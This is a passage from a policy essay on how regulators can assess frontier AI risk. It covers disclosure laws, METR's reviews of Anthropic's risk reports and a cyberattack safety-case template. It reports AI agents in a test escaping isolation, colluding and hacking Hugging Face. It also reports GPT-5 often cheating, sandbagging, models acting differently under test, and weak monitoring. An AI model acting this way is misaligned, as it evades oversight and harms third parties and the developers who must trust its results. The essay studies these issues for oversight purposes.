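The best comparison for results that staff privately distrust again comes from physics. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his signals to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked other scientists in the field about the paper, he found that he was the only one who had read it. They no longer believed Weber's results, although to an outsider the paper looked like work that could win a Nobel Prize.

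Staff at a developer may likewise know that half the tasks in a test are broken, or that one team's numbers never hold up. If the safety case cites those numbers, an official will probably give them the same weight as the rest. A regulator could learn some of this by asking staff which results they trust least and why. But Collins found that he could catch up on technical changes with a few emails or phone calls, while learning whose judgement to trust took years.

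### How much could a developer write down?

Buhl and colleagues argue that companies should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can produce an adequate safety case. In a footnote, they dismiss the worry that this would block a system whose developer had good reasons for confidence that could not be written down.

The footnote is probably right, because an engineer's feeling that a system is fine should not count for much when the question is whether it might kill a thousand people. But the footnote covers only reasons for thinking a system is safe. An engineer's feeling that something is wrong can be valuable even if the engineer can't explain it, because it tells the reviewer where to look. The developer also has a strong incentive to put its reasons for confidence into words, since it may have to delay a release if a good one goes unwritten. It has much less incentive to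 do the same for its staff's doubts, because the public bears the risk if a good reason for doubt is left out.

AI developers also keep far better records than the laser builders did. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, count the physical skill of building and handling equipment among the crucial kinds of tacit knowledge in scientific disputes. AI testers need very little of this skill. They can copy an entire set-up as software, and their logs can include every prompt, setting and failed run. If a model writes the code for an experiment, the company can also save the model's instructions and output as text. If Checkhov had kept such records, the Glasgow team could have read through his failed attempts without travelling.

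Access to logs and transcripts makes it much easier to recover details that nobody thought to mention, but the volume of material can also make those details hard to find. If a company handed over a million transcripts, the reviewer would still have to know which ones matter. AI tools can help with the search if someone can tell them what to look for. Logs also record what the staff did, but often not how they interpreted it or why they ignored a result.

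Rerunning a test can reveal some of what the logs leave unclear. *Replication after Collins*, an ethnography of psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, describes how replication makes researchers think about the role of skill and what counts as the same experiment. If a regulator's team repeats a developer's test and gets a different score, both sides have to work out what they did differently, which may be something neither had thought to write down.

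Finally, people take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Four of the 12 transfers of knowledge in Collins's laser study involved someone moving to another laboratory for an extended period. The UK institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, who can judge a good deal that a report leaves out. But like the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos, each of them knows only part of the work, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. Someone who left a developer two years ago will know how such companies train and test their models, but will not have seen the current ones built.

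## What must developers disclose to governments, and what can a regulator learn from it?

Former employees can't describe a developer's current models, so a regulator has to get that information from the company. In December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) are the two disclosure rules in force for frontier AI. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

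### The federal rule that came first

The United States had a national reporting rule before any of these. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly genetic sequences, and that the order did not specify what a report had to contain.

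In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that developers notify it every quarter, after which officials would send questions and the companies would have 30 days to answer. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 did not revive the reporting duty, because it relies on voluntary access.

### Who reports what, and to whom

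The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

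For each of these models, the Code's safety and security chapter requires a Model Report, which comes close to a safety case. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how much safety margin it has, and what conditions would undermine its reasoning. It must also describe its tests, attach any reports from outside evaluators, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

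California's act requires less. Under the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish its safety framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

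The act also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The final version keeps them confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, and cuts the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

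New York copied most of California's act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act omits that ban, along with the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

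| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | As in California, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
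| Who receives reports | AI Office | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Report on a new model | By release, though parts can follow up to 15 working days later | By release | By release |
| Report on internal use | No separate report | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
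| Report on incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Permitted redactions | In the AI Office's copy, only what national security law requires | In published documents, trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety | As in California |
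| Can the recipient ask questions, demand data or test the model? | Yes, all three | The act gives no such power | It can send questions to a named contact and write new reporting rules, but has no express power to test |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The seemingly small differences between the two states may matter a good deal. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the new office to require more reporting if this would improve safety and transparency, and to share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's act expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but it doesn't mention these summaries, and it limits access to staff who need to know. California emergency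 officials may therefore have trouble sharing a summary with someone who could help them interpret it.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could spare each state from hiring its own experts, but the reports could leak from more places.

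### Amendments and a possible federal override

The EU has left these duties largely unchanged. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change how SB 53 defines the models and developers it covers.

The federal government could still override the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and lawyers at DWT think California's and New York's could be prime targets. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so overriding them would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

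Congress has at least two drafts of AI legislation to consider. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes one that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from enforcing laws on AI model development for three years. The draft has a sponsor from each party, but a safety group complained that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

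Senate negotiators have gone further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials with that power would need far more expertise than those who only receive reports, because they would have to decide which models are unsafe. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

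### An incident that nobody had to report

As Narayan describes, in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

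Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The act defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt or killed, and a cyberattack counts if it does harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either.

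State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that settling for the narrower law was a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for details of its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the attack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. A subpoena can produce far more information than a quarterly summary, but Bonta issued his only after something had gone wrong.

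### Reading a risk summary

Suppose the developer whose model broke into 2 of 40 practice networks starts using that model in-house and sends California its quarterly summary. The developer reports the score, adds that its framework sets the danger threshold at 10 networks, and concludes that the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack from internal use is low.

An official can tell that the company claims to have done an assessment and is legally responsible for what it says about the result. The official can also check the published framework to confirm that the threshold is 10. If the next summary reports 9 networks, the official will know that the model has probably improved, or that the testing has.

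The official cannot conclude that the model is unable to break into the other 38 networks, or that a model scoring 9 would be safe. The test may also address the wrong risk. Internal use might be dangerous because the model could tamper with company systems that staff have already let it access, and the official would learn little about that from a test of breaking in from outside.

If no summary arrives, the official learns even less. The company must summarise "any assessment", so a missing summary might mean that it broke the law, chose a different schedule, or had no new assessment to report.

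| What the official lacks | Reason | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget | Not required | A rule that lists what a summary must contain |
| Whether staff now use a newer version | Not required | A duty to report major changes |
| Results from tests the company abandoned | Not required | Access to the logs |
| The flaws built into the practice networks | Withheld as secret, since a leak would spoil the test | A confidential inspection |
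| How the company protects the model's weights | Withheld as secret, since thieves could use it | A confidential inspection by security specialists |
| Whether a threshold of 10 networks is low enough | Supplied, but the official cannot judge it | Someone who knows how real attacks unfold |
| Whether the model failed or gave up early | Supplied in sample transcripts, but the official cannot tell | An experienced tester |

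The missing facts at the top of this table are the easiest to get. California's act sets no minimum content for the internal-use summary, and requiring a page of details about the test would answer several obvious questions. New York could probably require such a page without new legislation.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some of it is justified. Both states require a developer that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and an investigator may be able to obtain it later. The redaction clauses cover only published documents, so they don't let a developer black out parts of its confidential summary. But the developer has little need to, because it writes the summary itself and can leave out a detail without the official seeing a gap.

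The EU's AI Office would start with much more information. In its Model Report on the same system, the developer would have to describe how it elicited the model's abilities and justify its conclusion that the risk was acceptable. The five random samples would also show the Office a little of what the model did.

If a broken tool spoiled 5% of the runs, however, five random samples would have only about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including a spoiled run. The Office would need about 59 samples for a 95% chance. The Code lets the Office ask for more samples, but someone there has to think to ask, and then has to recognise a broken tool in a transcript.

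*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs would not be enough to assess it, because the model may still behave differently when it recognises a test. By contrast, the paper points out, any reviewer with statistical training could assess COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, if its maker revealed the method.

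### A proposal for fuller reporting

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposed a broader system in 2024 in which developers would report to governments, each other and independent experts. What each recipient got would depend on how commercially sensitive the information was.

Only governments would receive details of how companies train and use their models, including training runs still in progress. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about test results, incidents, dangerous abilities and safeguards. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to join.

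This is a good answer to most worries about trade secrets. An incident report can explain what the model did without revealing its architecture or training data, and a company could send details of dangerous abilities only to the agencies that need them. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. A new method for making a model safer may also be a commercial advantage, and it's uncertain whether rivals should see it.

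The Hugging Face attack would have been reportable under the proposal, which covers systems gaining access to an unauthorised network and includes "near misses" as well as actual harm. Developers would also report some of the details missing from the California summary. For biological risks, these include the size and skills of the testing team, the supporting software it gave the model, and any extra training. An experienced reader could use these to judge how hard the team had tried.

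Companies may fear that candid reports will be used against them in court, or avoid rigorous tests so that they have nothing bad to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability that arises from reporting, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. If legislators made the protection too broad, a company could disclose a serious danger, do nothing about it, and escape responsibility for the harm.

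The proposal's answer to the risk of overloading officials is less complete. It would divide the reports among specialist agencies, so that biosecurity staff read about biology and cybersecurity staff about hacking. Independent experts would advise on what developers should report, and governments would get money to analyse the reports. When a report raised concerns, officials could consult specialists, question the developer, or run further tests.

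Splitting up the reports would help, but it could also separate facts that need to be read together. A model that is mediocre at both hacking and biology might still help someone break into a laboratory and use what is there. Money doesn't guarantee expertise. Kolt and colleagues partly concede this when they call the necessary mix of security, technical skill, legal authority and independence a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow.

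### The case for disclosure

Disclosure can be worthwhile even when the official who receives it understands only part of it, because a company can get into legal trouble for false written claims. Both state laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. An executive who might casually tell a journalist that a model is safe has reason to check with the engineers before signing a report.

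The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 counts as a large developer, while the EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million. Both states also exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption seems fair, but it means the ban deters lies much better than it deters poor testing. If a company honestly relies on a weak test, a prosecutor would have to show that a reasonable developer would not have relied on it, which takes expertise that the regulator lacks.

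Publication also lets people outside government look for problems. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. This may have violated SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Checking whether a company has published what it promised doesn't require experience of training frontier models. Independent researchers can also question the tests themselves, which a small state office could never do for every model. Outsiders can't check the internal-use summaries, because only officials see them.

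California's whistleblower protections may help regulators learn some of what a summary omits. The act protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general. It requires reasonable cause, so an engineer who merely feels that a score is too low probably wouldn't qualify, though one who knows that half the tasks in a test are broken might.

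A regulator could also learn its job from regular reports. If five developers each sent New York a summary every quarter, its staff would have 20 to compare after a year. They might notice that one company never states its computing budget, though another always does, and write a rule requiring all developers to state it. The office will charge developers for its running costs, so it may be able to afford specialists. It is part of a department that has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. New York opened registration for developers in November 2026, and a week later its attorney general announced a team to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

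But reading 20 summaries will not teach officials much unless they also find out which ones were wrong. To do that, they would have to compare reassuring summaries with what the models later did, but both states require developers to report only the gravest incidents. If the laws work and catastrophes stay rare, officials could read summaries for years without learning to recognise a bad one. Requiring developers to report near misses, as Kolt and colleagues propose, would give officials much more to learn from.

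## What did outside reviewers learn when a developer showed them internal evidence?

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a small nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, see much of the evidence behind the company's claims about risk, including evidence it kept from the public. METR, based in Berkeley, California, is a third-party assessor, an organisation that examines a system or the argument for its safety but is neither a developer nor a regulator. METR's staff already knew how to test frontier models, so their reviews are the closest thing available to a test of whether access closes the expertise gap.

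The reviews mostly concern Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company published a 186-page version in August and kept a fuller version internal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, examined the section on models that might pursue unintended aims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, is a much larger study of whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

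| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Research speed assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, as Anthropic argued? | Was Anthropic improving its models faster than before, and was AI the reason? |
| Material | Only the internal Risk Report | Test scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, employee surveys, and the internal Risk Report |
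| Effort | "Relatively lightweight", in the reviewers' words | The equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks |
| Interviews | None | About 15 employees |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Conclusion | Probably yes, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | About twice as fast, with AI probably responsible for most of the change |
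| Confidence | A best guess, with little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk | A rate of 1.3 or three times the old one would not have surprised METR |
| Missing from the public version | Examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

### Agreeing for a different reason

Anthropic made eight claims in its case on misalignment. It argued, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that it is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. A reader could reasonably conclude that several separate barriers stood between the models and a disaster.

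Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They considered the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The outside reviewers were therefore relying mostly on an inability argument. A regulator who recorded only that the company and the reviewers had both rated the risk "low" would not know that the reviewers might not agree about the next model. Repeating the assessment on that model might not help either, because the reviewers doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

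The reviewers also thought that Anthropic's monitoring, the systems that check what its models do inside the company, was weaker than the public version suggested. They reached this view after reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public. The public version has a long appendix on monitoring, with a section on its limitations. An official who read it closely would have known that the monitoring had limitations but would have had no way to tell how serious they were.

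It's hard for outsiders to say how much expertise this took, because the examples are still secret. An official who read them might have become worried too, or might have taken them for the ordinary failures of any large monitoring system.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

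In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The internal version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the internal version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

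METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

A regulator with only the public text would probably have recorded the threshold as uncrossed. A security commentator's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written the day after publication, gave some hint to the contrary, noting that the company still rated this risk "low" but with less conviction because its models had become too capable for its best tests. But the published sentence did not show that the company itself thought it might be wrong.

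An official with no experience of training models could have understood the private wording and, with both versions side by side, spotted the difference in a few minutes, so the problem here was almost entirely an information gap. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

### How METR estimated the speed of research

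METR's own estimate took more skill. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

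That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, though an official might look no further. METR also tried other assumptions, such as different distributions of task difficulty, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

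In interviews, staff offered explanations that were missing from the numerical data. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this figure as very loose evidence, though it is the most striking in the assessment and could easily have misled an inexperienced reader. An experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait for computing power, and it may fail.

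METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement very uncertain. Its team was not unanimous about the overall rate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and the developer were unsure how to put it together. METR may have learned most of what the staff knew from its fifteen interviews, but the staff did not know the answer either. This complicates the idea that insiders have an answer that outsiders cannot get from them.

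### What the redactions cost

The public can see METR's conclusions about research speed but not most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

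Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

That is a respectable reason not to publish. If METR is right that AI research is accelerating, a cautious person would keep a method for accelerating it further private. It is a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from a regulator that can protect secrets, because METR's staff saw the evidence and an official could in principle see it on similar terms.

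Cotra's article shows how far an expert can get without it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. From the public text, she worked out how much AI must be helping each researcher if it has doubled the overall pace:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
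2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. The easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra notes that her result is close to the 12-fold figure from the staff polls, but this is weak confirmation given METR's view of the polls. More importantly, her calculation assumes METR is right that AI caused the acceleration, and she could not check this because METR's reasons for believing it are redacted.

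### What expertise added

An earlier review shows more clearly what experts contribute beyond access. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the company's report.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees. METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options too coarse, and the questions poorly framed. It also knew from its own research that people are bad at answering such questions. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

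METR agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that anyone had used it to automate a whole field of research. An official who had only Anthropic's report would have had little basis for choosing between accepting a bad argument and rejecting a correct conclusion.

Most of these criticisms did not require secret knowledge of how to train a frontier model. A good survey statistician could have made several of them, and a careful clerk with the raw answers could have found the miscount. Testing the model independently is harder, but the UK institute can do that too. The review suggests a regulator could learn much of what it needs from people who have never worked for a developer.

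METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists five redacted passages and Anthropic's answers to over two dozen questions among its sources. METR needed expertise to make use of this access, because it had to know what to ask.

An outsider's request for evidence can be useful before the outsider has read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents with misconfigured tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff realised that the search had missed a set, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic had not known it held this evidence, so no one could have disclosed the incident earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

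### Reviews of other developers

METR did a comparable review of OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. It asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about the model, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it had often cheated. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, said the redactions covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none affected the conclusions.

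In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR was assessing whether AI agents working inside the companies might cause harm on purpose. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

How much a developer redacts therefore seems to depend heavily on what reviewers ask about. Evidence that an agent misbehaves is embarrassing but of little use to competitors, whereas evidence about how a company speeds up its research is valuable to them. If that pattern holds, the public will know least about the risks from rapid progress.

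### How far the reviews can be trusted

METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, and its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, including some that Anthropic supplied for the November assessment. The UK institute is one of METR's donors, and the EU AI Office pays it for technical advice, so if a government wants a second opinion on METR's work, its own experts may already work with METR.

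Access matters more than money here, because Anthropic could decline METR's requests for data and a reviewer who embarrasses a company may not be invited back. METR's criticisms suggest it has not been silenced, but outsiders cannot tell whether it softened anything. Anthropic also had reasons to welcome the attention. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid acceleration supports that call and may also appeal to investors.

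The November team worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received use of the unreleased models. Anthropic has since gone further, announcing "employee-like access" for METR on 15 October, which it said was meant to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, although Anthropic can still require redactions. The misalignment review began before this arrangement and did not include such access.

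Even the earlier access would take a lot of skilled labor to replicate. The November assessment took two and a half people most of a quarter to study one question at one company. To keep monitoring five developers this closely, a regulator would need about a dozen equally skilled people for that question alone.

The developer in these reviews had chosen to take part. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR wrote that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. A regulator would also have to review developers that try to game the process.

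## How would a regulator review a safety case, and where would a lack of expertise matter?

No regulator yet has the job of approving a frontier AI system's safety case before release, but a published template gives a good idea of what the job would involve. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks. Four of its seven authors worked at the UK institute and the other three at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They offered the template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could turn out to be false.

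The template uses decomposition and substitution to turn one big claim into smaller ones that are specific enough for evidence to support. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, so that "no cyber risk" becomes "no risk from each kind of attack". This works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces an untestable claim with a similar one that can be tested, so that "the model cannot help attack a power grid" becomes "the model fails these hacking exercises". This works only if the replacement is a fair one. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

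Suppose the developer whose model broke into 2 of 40 practice networks writes its safety case this way:

1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. The company has tested for known kinds of attack, and monitoring after release will deal with new kinds.
3. The easiest known route to serious harm is for a technical person with no hacking experience to use the model against critical infrastructure, such as a water company.
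4. A model that could make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice would break into at least 10 of the 40 practice networks.
5. The model broke into 2.
6. The testers got the model to do its best.

### Choosing what to test

For claim 1, the reviewer has to ask what "unacceptable" means. Goemans and colleagues deliberately stated the objective in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk. Deciding how much risk to accept also means weighing the model's benefits, which takes political authority more than technical knowledge. An uninformed reviewer might insist on a number and be reassured by it, even though the tests don't support it.

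For Claim 2, a reviewer would need to ask how the developer would notice an attack unlike any before it, and how fast the developer could respond. The template requires evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. A reviewer who has never handled a cyberattack might just check that all three documents exist, without the experience to know that the harm may spread before anyone notices it, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to switch off a popular product. The emergency plan is also nearly useless for an open-weight model, since the developer can't take back the copies.

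To assess claim 3, the reviewer needs to know how real attacks happen. The template focuses on the easiest scenarios because a model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may not know what the easiest route is. A reviewer with good contacts in an intelligence agency could know more than the developer. The likely mistake is to assume that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. A model might be bad at guiding a beginner through a simple break-in and still be very good at spotting flaws in code, which most people find hard.

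The template is also dated. Its scenarios cover people using AI to attack others, and in 2024 Goemans and colleagues called attacks by AI systems acting on their own speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A reviewer who used the template as a checklist could find every item complete without ever asking whether the model might attack someone when no user wanted it to.

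### Whether the test resembles a real attack

Claim 4 uses results on practice networks to stand in for results on real ones. It could be wrong if the practice networks are too unlike real ones or if 10 is the wrong threshold.

A reviewer needs practical hacking knowledge to compare the networks with real infrastructure. Someone without that knowledge may think forty networks are enough. An experienced reviewer would want to know what the two successes had in common, because the low overall score would be misleading if those were the two networks most like a real water company's. Goemans and colleagues also warn that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on.

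The threshold depends on how well apprentices do without the model. Goemans and colleagues say the best way to find out is to run an experiment, although volunteers may not try as hard as real attackers. Checking the experiment takes ordinary skill in research design. For example, if the company recruited its apprentices from a champion hacking team, they might average 10 networks when typical apprentices would manage only 4. The model's score of 2 would then be much closer to the danger level than it looked.

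The template also assumes, without evidence, that only the tasks and the threshold of the test matter. An inexperienced reviewer could easily miss this assumption because there is no document to check.

### Whether the model did its best

Reviewing claim 5 means checking that the score is accurate and that the test suits the scenario. A government team can rerun the test, and a statistician can check the analysis. But claim 3 is about a person using the model, and in this test the model may have worked alone. A reviewer without the relevant expertise could confirm the score without noticing this mismatch. The template's alternative is a human uplift experiment, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help, but these experiments are expensive and hard to run well. Tests of the model alone are still useful because a technically skilled attacker could use the model to build an agent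 more capable than themselves.

Claim 6 depends most on experience with frontier models. Goemans and colleagues identify two ways it could fail. The testers could make too little effort, or the model could deliberately underperform, which is called "sandbagging".

How much elicitation effort is adequate depends on the attacker in the scenario. Modest effort may be enough for a beginner, but for a hostile state the testers should use every known method, including further training on relevant examples, until more work brings little improvement. The reviewer has to judge whether another month of work would have raised the score from 2 to 12. For the most part, only people who have spent months doing this with similar models can make a reasonable guess. Even they may not know what a foreign intelligence service could achieve by training the model on a private collection of software flaws. A low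 threshold gives some protection against this uncertainty.

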